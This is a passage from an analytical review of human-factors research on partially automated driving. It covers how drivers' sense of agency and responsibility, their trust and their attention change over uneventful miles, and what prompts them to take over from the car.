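The fourth condition, full automation, is harder to interpret because participants pressed nothing. They judged the time between a green light and the message instead, which may partly explain their longer estimates. The effect on time estimates also disappeared at 750 milliseconds, which is odd because earlier experiments had found binding at 250 milliseconds and less of it at longer delays. Berberian and colleagues suggest that the delay at which binding occurs depends on the task. If so, we can't assume that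 binding found with one delay on a flight display also occurs with the near-instant response of a steering wheel.

Every trial also contained a conflict that somebody had to resolve, so the experiment shows that automation reduces agency at moments that call for action, but it doesn't compare these with quiet moments. In a Level 2 car, the level of automation is the same in both kinds of moment, but how much the driver does changes.

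Later work found that some automation can strengthen people's sense of agency. *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* (Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada, 2021) reports two experiments, each with 30 people, who used a joystick to keep a cursor on a moving target. Without their knowledge, a computer reduced their tracking error by a fixed percentage. At 33%, participants felt more in control than they did with no help. Their ratings then levelled off, began to fall once the automation exceeded 90%, and were lower under full automation than with no help.

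At 90% automation, only a tenth of a participant's error showed on the screen, yet participants didn't feel they had lost control. But they were also working as hard as ever, because the cursor vanished if they stopped moving it for more than a second. A driver on a quiet road, by contrast, has little to do and knows that the car is steering. The results from Ueda and colleagues therefore suggest that having only a small share in the outcome isn't enough to destroy the sense of agency, and that inactivity or knowledge of the automation must play some part.

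Knowing that a computer is helping probably isn't enough to weaken the sense of agency either. Wen and colleagues describe a computer game in which players steered a dot towards a goal and the computer ignored their wrong key presses. This help increased their sense of agency when the game was difficult, and another research group found the same even when players knew about the help. Inactivity is the more likely cause of drivers' weaker sense of responsibility, though none of these experiments tested it in a car.

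The few driving studies suggest that assistance reduces drivers' sense of agency. In a simulator experiment that Wen and colleagues review, the assistance steered only when the car was leaving the road, which is much less than Level 2 automation does. Drivers still reported significantly less agency than when they drove manually, probably because they could feel the system intervening. *Deceleration Assistance Mitigated the Trade-off Between Sense of Agency and Driving Performance* starts from the same general finding and tests whether a braking aid can avoid this loss by doing what the driver already intends. Wen and colleagues also cite studies in which the mere presence of another person or a robot reduced people's sense of agency, even though they had full control.

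### From agency to responsibility

This does not yet show that a driver who loses agency will also feel less responsible. George and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who felt they had not caused an action were less likely to accept moral responsibility for its outcome. In their own experiment, however, participants' feelings of control and responsibility did not rise together.

*Experience of agency and sense of responsibility* (2011), by Moretto, Walsh and Haggard, is often cited for the link between the two. Participants performed simple manual actions in scenarios with unpredictable consequences, which were moral in some scenarios and merely economic in others. They perceived the consequence as closer in time to their action when it was moral than when it was economic, and when it was severely negative than when it was moderately negative. Moretto and colleagues suggest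 that this perceived closeness in time may be a basic marker of the sense of responsibility.

This fits the idea that little feels at stake on an empty road and that the driver's sense of agency is therefore weak. But Moretto and colleagues changed the stakes and measured agency, whereas the usual explanation of quiet driving depends on the reverse effect, that losing agency reduces felt responsibility. Their results could also mean that higher stakes increase both agency and responsibility, with neither causing the other.

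Later research has supported the general connection without settling its direction. *Emotional valence, sense of agency and responsibility* (2016) found that positive outcomes could strengthen part of the binding effect, provided that people expected neither the outcome nor that it would be positive. So binding doesn't simply increase as outcomes get worse. *Sense of agency predicts severity of moral judgments* (Spaccasassi, Cenka and colleagues, 2023) found in an online pilot experiment that people with a stronger sense of agency judged accidental harm more strictly. That experiment tested how people judge others' actions, which differs from feeling responsible for one's own.

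Frith (2014), in *Action, agency and responsibility*, traces the feeling of responsibility to the experience of agency that binding creates and to counterfactual reasoning, the thought that one could have acted otherwise. An idle driver may lack the first but still have the second, because they know they could have braked at any moment. This would help explain why most drivers say they are responsible for a car they are barely controlling.

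### Measuring what the driver contributes

Drivers can also feel less responsible when they think that they could have steered but the result would have been the same. Similarly, one Delft driver felt less responsible on seeing that the car would manage. This is a judgement about how much the driver contributed, and it may be accurate.

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, set out a way to calculate how much a person contributes when working with an automated system. The result is a measure of causal responsibility, averaged over many occasions. For a simple choice between two options, it is

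Resp = H(X|Y) ÷ H(X),

where X is the human's action and Y is the automation's output. H stands for entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 99 times in 100 has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, because anyone who always guesses heads will nearly always be right. The general formula multiplies the probability p of each possible result by log₂(1/p) and adds up the products.

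H(X) is how uncertain an observer would be about the human's action if they knew nothing else. H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains after they see the automation's output. It equals H(X,Y) − H(Y), the entropy of the action and output together minus the entropy of the output alone. Resp is 0 if seeing the output removes all uncertainty about the human's action, and 1 if it removes none.

Suppose a car repeatedly comes up behind slower vehicles. Each time, the automation stays behind or overtakes with equal probability, and the driver reverses its choice with probability e. X is the manoeuvre the driver settles on, by leaving the automation alone or overruling it. Both manoeuvres are equally likely whatever e is, so H(X) is 1 bit.

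On a quiet road, let e be 0.01. There are two ways for the driver and the automation to agree, each with a probability of 0.495, and two ways for them to disagree, each with a probability of 0.005. The joint entropy of these four cases is 1.08 bits. Since H(Y) is 1 bit,

Resp = (1.08 − 1) ÷ 1 = 0.08.

If the driver reverses three choices in ten in critical situations, the joint entropy is 1.88 bits and Resp is 0.88. A driver whose sense of responsibility reflected their contribution would therefore feel barely responsible on the quiet road and highly responsible in danger, as reported.

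The numbers are invented, and the large difference between them comes from assuming that the driver overrules the automation much more often in critical situations. If the automation handled critical situations as well as empty roads, the driver would have no more reason to overrule it in one than in the other, and would still contribute little.

The average over a whole trip can also be misleading. If 1% of the episodes are critical, the driver reverses 1.29% of all choices, which gives a Resp of about 0.10. The critical episodes barely affect this average, though they may determine whether anyone gets hurt. Douer and Meyer assume that the behavior of the human and the system is statistically stable over time, which isn't true of a trip that switches from calm to emergency.

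Most Level 2 drivers report more than a little responsibility for a trip, so the feeling does not simply follow how much they contribute. If it did, a driver who contributed a tenth would report very little. Feeling that they contribute little seems, at most, to reduce a sense of responsibility that has other sources.

### Where the measure goes wrong

Increasing e further shows that Resp is an imperfect measure of control.

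| Probability that the driver reverses the automation's choice | Resp |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 0.3 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0 |

When e = 1, the driver overrules the automation every time and so decides every manoeuvre. Resp is still 0, because an observer who sees the automation's choice can perfectly predict the driver's choice. A driver who decides by tossing a coin gets the highest possible Resp.

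Real drivers are unlikely to reverse everything the automation does, so this may not matter much at the low rates of intervention that seem typical of quiet driving. A bigger problem is that someone who checks each manoeuvre and finds no fault gets the same score as someone who is asleep, as long as the automation makes no mistakes. The two differ only when it does, and rare mistakes hardly affect the average. The measure also ignores time, so it can't show whether a driver who wanted to intervene had enough time to do so.

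Douer and Meyer discuss another approach, which looks at whether a person's action made a difference to a particular outcome. Responsibility is 1 ÷ (N + 1), where N is the smallest number of things that would have to be different for the action to become decisive. If a driver steers gently along with a car that is already keeping its lane, letting go would change nothing unless the automation also failed, so N is 1 and the driver scores 1/2. If a driver's braking saves the motorcyclist, the action is already decisive, so N is 0 and the driver scores 1.

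Looking back at the particular case also assigns the driver more responsibility in the emergency, and it gives a sensible result for a driver who always overrules the automation. Douer and Meyer reject this approach for their purposes because it requires a known set of actions and a known outcome, whereas designers need an average over events that haven't happened yet. But it may well be closer to how drivers think when they wonder whether they made a difference just then.

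### Do people notice how little they contribute?

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested their measure on 90 students in Tel Aviv. In a simplified factory quality-control task, participants saw a rectangle on a screen and had to accept it as intact or reject it as defective. Defective items tended to be longer, but the two groups overlapped, so nobody could be right every time. A red or green light showed an automated classifier's classification of the item. After each trial, participants learned whether they had been right, and they won or lost points accordingly.

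In the first experiment, 60 students each used two classifiers, one that was right 87% of the time and one that was right 69% of the time. Half the students had an easy version of the task, with little overlap between the groups of rectangles, and the rest had a hard one. In the second experiment, another 30 students did the hard version with two classifiers that were equally good at telling defective items from intact ones. One was overcautious and caught nearly all the defects but also flagged 65% of the intact items.

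Douer and Meyer calculated how much a perfectly rational user would contribute and how much participants actually contributed. They also asked participants how much they had relied on the classifier and whether they could have done as well without it. The last column below gives the average answer on a scale from 1 to 7, where higher scores mean participants felt they had contributed more.

| Task | Classifier | Predicted | Actual | Perceived contribution |
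| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | Less accurate | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Easy | Accurate | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Hard | Less accurate | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Hard | Accurate | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Hard (second experiment) | Accurate | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Hard (second experiment) | Overcautious | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

Participants' views of their contribution largely tracked their actual contribution. Across the six averages, the correlation was 0.98 between predicted and actual contribution and 0.94 between actual and perceived contribution. However, six averages are a small sample, and they reveal little about how well any one person judged their own part. Correlations can also be high when the predicted values are far from the actual ones. Here, the predictions ranged from 12% to 87%, but the actual figures ranged only from 43% to 85%.

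Participants who had the hard task and the accurate classifier made the largest errors. They should have contributed 12% but contributed more than 40%, because they trusted their own eyes too much. They would have done better to ignore the rectangles and follow the light. Yet they also gave the lowest ratings of their own contribution, so people can interfere more than is useful and still feel that they are adding little.

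Participants looked at a rectangle and clicked a button on every trial, whichever classifier they had, but they still felt they contributed less when the classifier was better than they were. It is therefore plausible that a driver's sense of contributing can decline even if the car keeps them busy, for example by making them hold the wheel.

Douer and Meyer also found that these perceptions depended most on how good participants thought the classifier was, and less on how much participants actually contributed. A driver might likewise feel unnecessary because the car seems capable, whether or not it could handle what is ahead.

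### Judging oneself and judging others

Douer and Meyer measured what they call subjective responsibility with questions that don't use the word "responsible". The word appears only in a separate item, on whether "a human remains responsible" when aided by the system, which they treat as a rating of another person's responsibility.

Average agreement with this item ranged from 4.0 to 5.9 and was higher than participants' ratings of their own contribution in every comparison. Douer and Meyer converted both sets of scores to a common scale, compared them, and concluded that people judged others much as they judged themselves. But the items differ in more than whom they concern, because someone can believe that they contributed little and that a human is still responsible.

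The later study *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) describes the laboratory results differently, as a tendency to assign more responsibility to other people than to oneself. It then looks for the same tendency in an Israeli cheese factory, where sensors alert the control room when a milk container is empty so that the operator can start cleaning it. About once a month, a sensor reports that a full container is empty.

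An alert is correct 99.975% of the time. Even when the operator suspects a mistake, checking would waste about 748 shekels on average, while trusting the alert would cost about 11, so the best policy is always to trust it. The sensor's output then fully determines the operator's action, so the operator's responsibility (Resp) is 0.

Douer and colleagues described a case in which an operator trusted a false alert and ruined 2,000 litres of milk, and asked five employees with different jobs how responsible the operator was. The control-room operator thought the responsibility was low, because acting on such a reliable alert was normal and sensible. The shift supervisor, quality manager, chief financial officer and production worker all gave the operator in the case a high share of the responsibility.

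There was only one person per job, so this is more an illustration than a test. The operator was also judging an imagined colleague in the same job, which is an obvious reason to be lenient. The disagreement still shows how someone who follows a reliable machine can feel that they contributed nothing to a loss, while others think they clearly failed to prevent it.

### From sorting rectangles to supervising a car

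Some of the laboratory results should carry over to driving, because a Level 2 driver also works with a system that is sometimes better than they are and has to decide when to overrule it. Douer and Meyer mention driving at night or in fog, when a driver may depend almost entirely on the car's sensors and can add little despite having the authority to intervene.

Driving differs substantially from these experiments, however. The classifier only gave advice, and nothing happened until the participant clicked. A Level 2 car acts by itself, so a driver who does nothing has in effect accepted its choice. This probably makes the driver's contribution feel smaller than the participants' did. In the experiments, 40% of the items were defective and participants lost a point or two for each mistake. A driver may go for hours without needing to correct the car, and then one missed correction can kill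 someone. The experiments do not show whether people would keep feeling responsible for a contribution that is almost always trivial but occasionally vital.

Participants also found out after every trial whether they had been right, which helped them learn how much they were contributing. Drivers seldom get this information. Someone who brakes for a motorcyclist never learns whether the car was about to brake as well, and someone who doesn't intervene on an empty road sees only that the car managed without help. Drivers therefore learn about their own contribution mostly from miles on which they had nothing to add, and those miles can also make them trust the car more and watch the road less.

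## How attention and trust change over uneventful miles

Over days and weeks of uneventful driving, drivers can come to trust the automation more and check the road less, and they usually have no reason to reconsider. Researchers have recorded parts of this process by filming drivers and asking how much they trusted the automation. They rarely asked the same drivers how responsible they felt at the time, so the link between looking away and feeling less responsible is mostly an inference.

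### Why a clean record is weak evidence

It's reasonable to trust a car more after it has driven well. The trouble is that a clean record reveals very little about rare mistakes. Suppose one system makes a dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles on average, and a better one every 100,000 miles. If mistakes happen at random and at a constant rate, a driver's chance of covering the first 1,000 miles without one is

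e^(−1,000/10,000) ≈ 90% with the worse system, and

e^(−1,000/100,000) ≈ 99% with the better one.

So nine in ten drivers of the worse car will have a flawless first 1,000 miles, as will nearly all drivers of the better one, even though the worse car is ten times as likely to make a dangerous mistake. The difference is even harder to notice on quiet roads, because a car that can't detect motorcyclists drives well when there are none around. A driver who has started to look away may also miss small errors that would have been a warning.

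Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues tested how trust grows with use in a Munich simulator study, *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (2026). Each of 45 participants made the same 25-minute city commute five times over about two weeks, with Level 2 automation. For 22 participants, the automation handled everything. For the other 23, it reached five limits per drive, each announced by a takeover request four seconds before the automation switched off. City streets are hardly quiet, but the first four drives were uneventful for the group without limits, in that the automation made no mistakes.

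In that group, trust was clearly higher before the fourth and fifth drives than before the first. Participants looked away from the road about 20% of the time in every drive, with no significant change. The car's warnings may have kept this figure down, since it warned anyone who looked away for more than 5 seconds at once or for 10 seconds within 30 seconds. Single glances away from the road seemed to get longer, but Nkusi and colleagues did not test that trend statistically.

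Near the end of the last drive, the automation failed silently in both groups. It did not respond to a 10 km/h sign and kept driving towards a construction barrier, which was 5.8 seconds away at the posted 30 km/h.

| | No limits in earlier driving (22) | Announced limits (23) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stepped in only after passing the sign | 19 | 15 |
| Of these, came within 1.5 seconds of a collision | 8 | 4 |
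| Collided | 2 | 1 |

The group that had encountered the automation's announced limits reacted significantly faster to the silent failure (p = 0.039). Nkusi and colleagues conclude that announced limits keep trust realistic and drivers attentive. However, the two groups took part months apart, without random assignment, and the group with limits already trusted the automation less before its first drive. Nobody faced the silent failure on the first day, so the experiment can't show that five drives made people slower to react.

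### Underload, falling vigilance and complacency

Three things can go wrong when a driver has little to do. One is underload, in which the task demands too little to keep the driver mentally engaged. Researchers can estimate workload with the Detection Response Task, in which the driver responds to a simple recurring signal. Slower responses mean driving is taking more of the driver's attention.

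The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior* (2023) reports that, on real highways, this task indicated a higher workload with Level 2 automation than without it, rather than the expected underload, possibly because drivers were paying more attention to their surroundings. Supervising an unfamiliar system in a controlled trial may well be more work than driving, but that may change after drivers have used the system on many commutes.

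Vigilance is the ability to keep noticing rare events, and it tends to decline the longer someone watches for them. Researchers usually measure this decline by how many signals people miss, or how slowly they react, as the minutes pass. *Audiovisual messages may improve the processing of traffic information and driver attention* (2024), a study of partially automated driving that recorded brain activity, describes one hypothesis that links the decline to underload, in which too little work leaves the driver under-aroused. But a driver can also lose vigilance while trying hard to concentrate.

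Complacency means trusting the automation and therefore checking it less often than its reliability justifies. To measure it, researchers need to know how often drivers look at the road and how often they would have to look to catch a failure in time. A trust questionnaire isn't enough, because a driver may trust the car and still watch it closely. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* (2026) reports that people supervising an automated task move their eyes differently when they disengage from it than when their vigilance falls. If the same holds in cars, a camera might eventually distinguish a tired driver from one who has stopped bothering to look.

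Vigilance falls within a single drive and should recover after a rest, whereas complacency can build up over weeks. Month-long studies of drivers therefore provide evidence mostly about complacency.

### Fourteen drivers and a month with Autopilot

In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2025) observed 14 people who had never used partial automation. Twelve were men, and the average age was 39. Each drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 as their own car for a month, and together they covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot, Tesla's older Level 2 system. Cameras recorded their faces, their hands and the road.

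At that time, Autopilot monitored attention only by detecting whether the driver applied force to the steering wheel. If it detected none, it displayed a silent reminder. If the driver didn't respond, it added sounds, and eventually it slowed the car and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. Mueller and colleagues analysed what drivers did during these reminders and in the ten seconds before and after.

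| | Change from week 1 to week 4 |
| --- | --- |
| Silent reminders per 1,000 miles | 262 to 331 (up 26%) |
| Reminders that escalated, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 to 1.5 (down 64%) |
| Time with no hands on the wheel* | up 33 percentage points |
| Time on activities unrelated to driving* | up 9 points |
| Time looking down or over the shoulder* | up 9 points |
| Time looking at the car's central display* | down 8 points |

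*Around silent reminders that did not escalate.

The drivers had learned roughly how long they could disengage before getting a reminder. They disengaged more often but for shorter periods, and took their hands off the wheel again sooner after a reminder ended. The reminders evidently changed drivers' behavior, but it's much less clear that they made drivers more attentive.

The time drivers spent looking at the road can't have changed much, because they spent 9 percentage points more of their time looking down or over the shoulder and 8 points less looking at the display. They may have swapped one distraction for another, or stopped checking the display for information about the car. What drivers did with their hands and what other activities they took up are clearer signs of disengagement than where they looked.

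These results have two limitations. The analysis covers only the seconds around reminders, which appear after the driver's steering has fallen short in some way, so it doesn't show how attention changed over whole trips. Drivers also differed greatly, with one accounting for 12 of the 16 lockouts and ten having none.

*Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025) describes a Volvo field trial that covers whole stretches of highway, though the data are old. Between 2016 and 2019, 29 people each drove a 2017 Volvo S90 for four weeks. The car had a Level 2 system, Pilot Assist, which Volvo updated twice during the trial. The table gives the percentage of highway time that drivers spent on tasks such as eating, grooming or handling a phone.

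| Drivers | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the updates (10) | 12.1 | 16.8 | 5.7 | 18.8 |
| Between the updates (10) | 12.8 | 9.6 | 7.4 | 24.7 |
| After both updates (9) | 15.2 | 18.7 | 31.8 | 33.7 |

The 20 drivers who took part before the second update at first did fewer other things with Pilot Assist on than when driving themselves. Within a month, the number of other things they did with it on had more than tripled. *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), a summary by the IIHS, the American insurance institute that ran both studies with MIT, suggests that these drivers became bolder or more complacent, and the increase is consistent with growing complacency.

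However, the increase comes from very little driving. In the analysed footage from the last two weeks, the ten drivers before the updates used Pilot Assist for a total of 1.0 hour, and the ten between the updates used it for 0.6 hours. A few long meals during those drives could have produced the 24.7%. Drivers also used the automation less in the second half of the trial, which is odd if they were coming to trust it more.

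The nine drivers who joined after both updates used Pilot Assist for 26 hours and, from the start, were distracted for about a third of that time. Reagan and colleagues had told them mainly about the system's benefits, whereas the earlier drivers had heard more about its limits. These nine also drove more on highways and had newer software, so it's unclear which difference mattered. Still, some drivers evidently don't need weeks of uneventful miles before their attention leaves the road.

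### Easy traffic and demanding traffic

Neither study shows whether drivers turned to other tasks mainly in light traffic. Mueller and colleagues did not break down their results by traffic, and the Volvo figures combine all highway driving above 25 mph. No on-road study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared the same Level 2 drivers' attention in easy and demanding traffic.

The AAA Foundation's 2023 project tested drivers on two highway sections that differed in difficulty and also followed them on their commutes for six to eight weeks. *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*, by Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues, covers the commutes. It reports that drivers used the automation less when driving was more demanding and received more warnings as they became familiar with it.

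That choice complicates comparisons between automated and manual driving, including the one between Pilot Assist and manual driving. If people switch the automation on when the road is easy, they might have looked away more on those roads even without it.

Heavy traffic also gives drivers more evidence of what the car can't do. In AAA's *ADA Traffic Jam Evaluation* (2025), testers using driver assistance in congested traffic often had to intervene, and AAA singles out the cars' responses to vehicles cutting in and their lane centring. AAA tested the cars, not drivers' attention, but a driver who has to correct the car several times on the way to work will find it harder to believe that it needs no supervision.

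### How Tesla drivers describe their own supervision

Interviews with 103 Tesla owners in or before 2023 give more detail about traffic. Researchers recruited the owners, mostly in North America, through Tesla groups on social media and then through referrals, so the sample favours enthusiasts. All had access to both Autopilot and FSD Beta, an earlier version of Full Self-Driving that also drove on city streets. Tesla had chosen FSD Beta users partly by their safety scores, which probably excluded some of the least careful drivers.

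Several papers draw on these same interviews, so their findings can't independently confirm each other. *I will raise my hand and say ‘I over-trust Autopilot’* (Nordhoff and Hagenzieker, 2024) found that knowing the automation's limits did not guarantee proper use. *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2025) analysed the 99 interviews held in English to see whether drivers said they stayed alert, kept their hands on the wheel and were ready to intervene.

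Many drivers said their alertness and readiness to take over depended on the system. Twenty-six mentioned the driving mode when discussing alertness, and 28 when discussing readiness. They generally described themselves as vigilant with FSD Beta and more relaxed with Autopilot. One driver was less prepared with Autopilot because it had made fewer mistakes, and described "enjoying the ride versus driving pretty much".

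Some drivers also said they relaxed more on familiar roads or in light traffic. One no longer paid full attention on highways they knew. Another looked at the scenery or a passenger when there was nobody for a kilometre ahead, for longer than they could have while driving themselves. A third rested their feet away from the pedals unless there were many cars around or they trusted the system less in that place. Others said automation made them more attentive because they could watch the traffic around them instead of the lane markings.

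Suryana and colleagues conclude that drivers were less prepared to intervene when they had more confidence in the system. That fits the idea that visible errors keep drivers watching, but other differences between Autopilot and FSD Beta could also explain it. Drivers tended to use Autopilot on highways and FSD Beta in cities, where there is more to watch. Tesla had also warned them that FSD Beta "may do the wrong thing at the worst time". If FSD Beta's mistakes kept drivers alert, each improvement since then should have made them supervise it a little less closely, but these interviews are too old to test that.

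Drivers who admitted to relaxing were not rejecting responsibility for the driving. Suryana and colleagues counted 19 drivers who explicitly agreed that they had to maintain control and responsibility, and found no opposing theme. The other 80 didn't necessarily disagree, since the count includes only people who raised the point clearly. These answers are mostly about who would be at fault after a crash, which is assigned rather than felt responsibility.

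### Looking away as a sensible choice

Much of this looking away may be a sensible use of effort, since an empty road needs less watching than a busy one. Researchers can measure this need by briefly blocking drivers' view and seeing how long they can manage without it. *Interpretable Quantification of Scene-Induced Driver Visual Load* reviews this method and describes a 2020 study of highway driving, which found that drivers could do without the view less often, and for shorter periods, as traffic grew denser and gaps shortened.

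At 110 km/h, a car takes about 33 seconds to cover a clear kilometre of road, so a driver who looks at the scenery for two seconds adds almost no risk of hitting traffic ahead. The driver may feel fully responsible and have correctly judged that nothing needs attention yet.

But a clear road doesn't protect the driver from the car's own mistakes. If a car has 0.85 metres to spare on each side of its lane and starts drifting sideways at 0.5 metres per second, it crosses the line in 1.7 seconds. Whether a two-second glance away from the road is sensible therefore depends on how often the automation steers wrongly. A driver can't learn that from a thousand good miles, so even one who chooses conscientiously where to look can badly misjudge the risk.

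To separate these explanations, researchers would need to follow the same drivers over the same roads for several weeks, filming where they look and briefly asking them every few minutes how responsible they feel. The researchers would also need an independent measure of how much watching each stretch of road requires.

If drivers allocate effort sensibly, they should watch the road more when it demands more, and look up before they reach slower traffic rather than after the car gets into difficulty. Their sense of responsibility needn't change for this to happen. If they are growing complacent, they should look away more each week on the same stretch in the same traffic, and more than the system's actual error rate justifies. If a weaker sense of responsibility is the cause, they should look away more when they feel less responsible, even when the road demands just as much.

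Even that last result could be misleading, because trust might cause drivers both to look away and to feel less responsible. A stronger test would try to change how responsible drivers feel directly, for example by reminding a randomly chosen half of them of their role on quiet stretches, while keeping the automation and traffic the same. If the reminder raised their ratings of responsibility but not the time they spent watching the road, feeling less responsible would poorly explain why drivers look away.

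## Why danger makes drivers feel responsible and step in

Danger may make drivers feel responsible, and that feeling may make them brake. The evidence that the feeling makes them act comes mostly from interviews, in which people explain their own behaviour afterwards. Experiments show that drivers judge danger fairly well and step in more readily when they distrust the car, but hardly any of these experiments measured how responsible drivers felt.

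### From seeing the hazard to acting

The driver first has to notice the motorcyclist and then predict what the car will do. This is hard because a car that has failed to detect the rider and a car that is about to brake late behave identically for a second or two. The driver also compares the car's behaviour with what they would do, so a driver who would have slowed down 50 metres earlier will be uneasy sooner than one who always brakes late. Next they judge the time left. If they need a second to reach the pedal and half a second to brake, they can watch for about two seconds to see whether the car slows down. Then they act or keep waiting. A startled driver may well skip most of these steps.

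A driver who weighed everything up would step in when

p × L > c,

where p is the probability that the car won't deal with the hazard, L is how bad the collision would be, and c is the cost of stepping in. If a collision is 10,000 times as bad as a needless touch of the brakes, it's worth braking as soon as p exceeds 1 in 10,000. Nobody does this sum at the wheel, but it helps to show where responsibility could come in:

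- Possible harm to others raises L for a driver who cares about the rider's safety as well as their own.
- Expected blame also raises L, because the driver will have to answer for the crash. But it can raise c too, since a driver who grabs the wheel and hits something else may be blamed for that.
- Distrust raises p. It isn't the same as responsibility, but a driver who expects the car to fail has more reason to think that the outcome is up to them.
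- Knowing that nobody else can prevent the crash keeps p high. A driver who counts on automatic emergency braking will think p is lower.

Fear for one's own safety also raises L. Discomfort can even make c negative, because a driver who dislikes how the car is driving benefits from taking over even when there is no danger. Responsibility, fear and discomfort can therefore all make a driver brake, and a record of who braked and when isn't enough to identify the cause.

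### How closely drivers respond to real danger

*What happens when drivers of automated vehicles take over control in critical brake situations?* (2020) reports a simulator experiment in which 42 attentive participants in an automated car went through nine situations where the vehicle ahead braked. The situations differed in how hard that vehicle braked and in time headway, the time the car would take to cover the gap to it. Participants rated the objectively more dangerous situations as more critical, and they braked harder and changed lanes more often in those situations.

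In *What happens when drivers of automated vehicles take over control in critical lane change situations?*, Roche, Becker and Thüring (2022) had 60 participants each swerve around obstacles eight times in a simulator. This time the researchers varied the time to collision and how much of the tyres' grip the manoeuvre used. Again, participants' ratings rose with the objective danger. In both experiments, people reacted very fast at every level of danger and more violently than necessary.

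This is good evidence that people perceive danger, but weak evidence about the decision to step in, because the participants didn't make that decision. In the lane-change experiment, a sound signaled when to take over. Britten, Johns and colleagues (2023) point out in *Do you trust me?* that the braking experiment also required participants to take control. The danger could therefore affect how strongly people reacted, but not whether they reacted.

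In *Driver-initiated take-overs during critical braking maneuvers in automated driving*, Becker, Brandenburg and Thüring (2022) let drivers choose whether to take over when an automated car braked hard. In two simulator experiments with 100 participants in total, they first had people experience more or less reliable automation, so that some came to trust it more than others. Participants were more likely to take over when they trusted the automation less and when the headway was short. The amount of grip the braking used affected take-overs only in combination with trust and headway.

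Becker and colleagues experimentally changed people's trust, so their work is better evidence about causes than any interview. Their experiments show that distrust makes drivers step in. *Take-Over Intention during Conditionally Automated Driving in China*, a survey of 277 drivers in Hefei, is consistent with this. Drivers' perception of risk was related to their intention to take over only indirectly, through how much they trusted the vehicle's safety. Both results can be explained without drivers feeling responsible.

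Britten and colleagues found that most people did not intervene when their car avoided an obstacle on a test track. Participants had already spent about two hours on public roads in a modified Ford whose automation was simulated by an experimenter driving from the back seat. On the track, the car was following another vehicle at 45 mph in a simulated Level 3 mode when a cardboard box appeared in the lane. The car braked or swerved moderately to avoid it. Only two of the 34 participants with usable video intervened, although 37% of the braking group and 27% of the swerving group reached for the wheel.

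The participants had been told that they were the primary driver, but they knew that the experimenter behind them had a second set of controls and could use it if necessary, so they had good reason to think that somebody else could prevent a crash. Britten and colleagues cite simulator studies with much higher rates, from about 16% to over half of drivers. The manoeuvres also differed, so it's unclear how much the second set of controls mattered.

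In all these experiments, the car was already responding to the hazard, whereas a Level 2 car does nothing after a silent failure. Britten and colleagues also mention earlier studies of partial automation in which some drivers hit an object while looking at it with their hands on the wheel. Those drivers had completed the first step, seeing the hazard, but may have failed at the second because they expected the car to deal with it.

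### Taking over from a car that would have coped

Drivers also step in when the automation is handling the situation correctly. In *What Makes Conditional Automation Drivers Decide to Intervene?*, Muslim, Abe and colleagues (2024) tested 23 researchers from their own institute in a Level 3 simulator. Each participant met 12 versions of a situation in which a stopped vehicle blocked the lane on a two-way street. The car could handle every version. Participants didn't know this, but they did know that the car would never issue a takeover request.

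They intervened in 57 of the 276 overtakes. Adding up the results by oncoming traffic gives the following.

| Gap in the oncoming traffic | What the car did | Interventions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 400 m | Overtook without stopping | 8 of 92 (9%) |
| About 266 m | Stopped, waited, then overtook | 34 of 92 (37%) |
| About 33 m | Stopped, waited, then overtook | 15 of 92 (16%) |

Participants did not intervene most often when traffic was closest. With gaps of 33 metres, overtaking was clearly impossible, so participants would probably have waited, as the car did. With the larger gap, they could disagree with the car about whether to overtake, and they also doubted whether it had detected the distant vehicle. Interventions seem to have depended more on what participants expected the car to do, and how this compared with what they would have done, than on how near the other traffic was.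 More than half of the interventions came while the car was approaching the stopped vehicle, before the car moved into the opposite lane.

Muslim and colleagues conclude that participants took over because they thought the automation was driving unsafely, but their figures suggest that this is only part of the reason. Participants intervened 57 times and said they had wanted to intervene in another 108 overtakes, yet they called only 78 overtakes unsafe or slightly unsafe. So in at least 87 of these 165 cases, a participant took over or wanted to during an overtake that they afterwards called safe. They may have called it safe only because it ended well. But some participants also said they wanted control because the car was too slow or cautious, which sounds more like impatience than fear.

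In the 108 cases, participants resisted the urge to step in about twice as often as they acted on it. Nobody asked them how responsible they felt, so the cases don't show whether those who acted felt more responsible than those who waited.

A later experiment on real roads gives a better idea of what drivers are thinking when they take over. In *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues analysed the spoken thoughts of eight Dutch professionals who train driving examiners. In November 2024, the participants sat in the back of a car in traffic jams, with a dummy steering wheel and a live view of the road, while a hidden driver imitated a Level 3 system. They took control 43 times without being asked. The experimenters sometimes provoked this, for example by letting a large gap open ahead, so the count doesn't show how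 often drivers would normally take over.

Many of the drivers' reasons for taking over had little to do with immediate danger. They took over because the car was holding up traffic or leaving a gap that others could cut into, or because they wanted to make room for merging vehicles or take an exit. Although a Level 3 system would have let them look away, they mostly kept watching the road. One participant mentioned being a "legally responsible driver" when explaining why they checked the neighbouring lanes.

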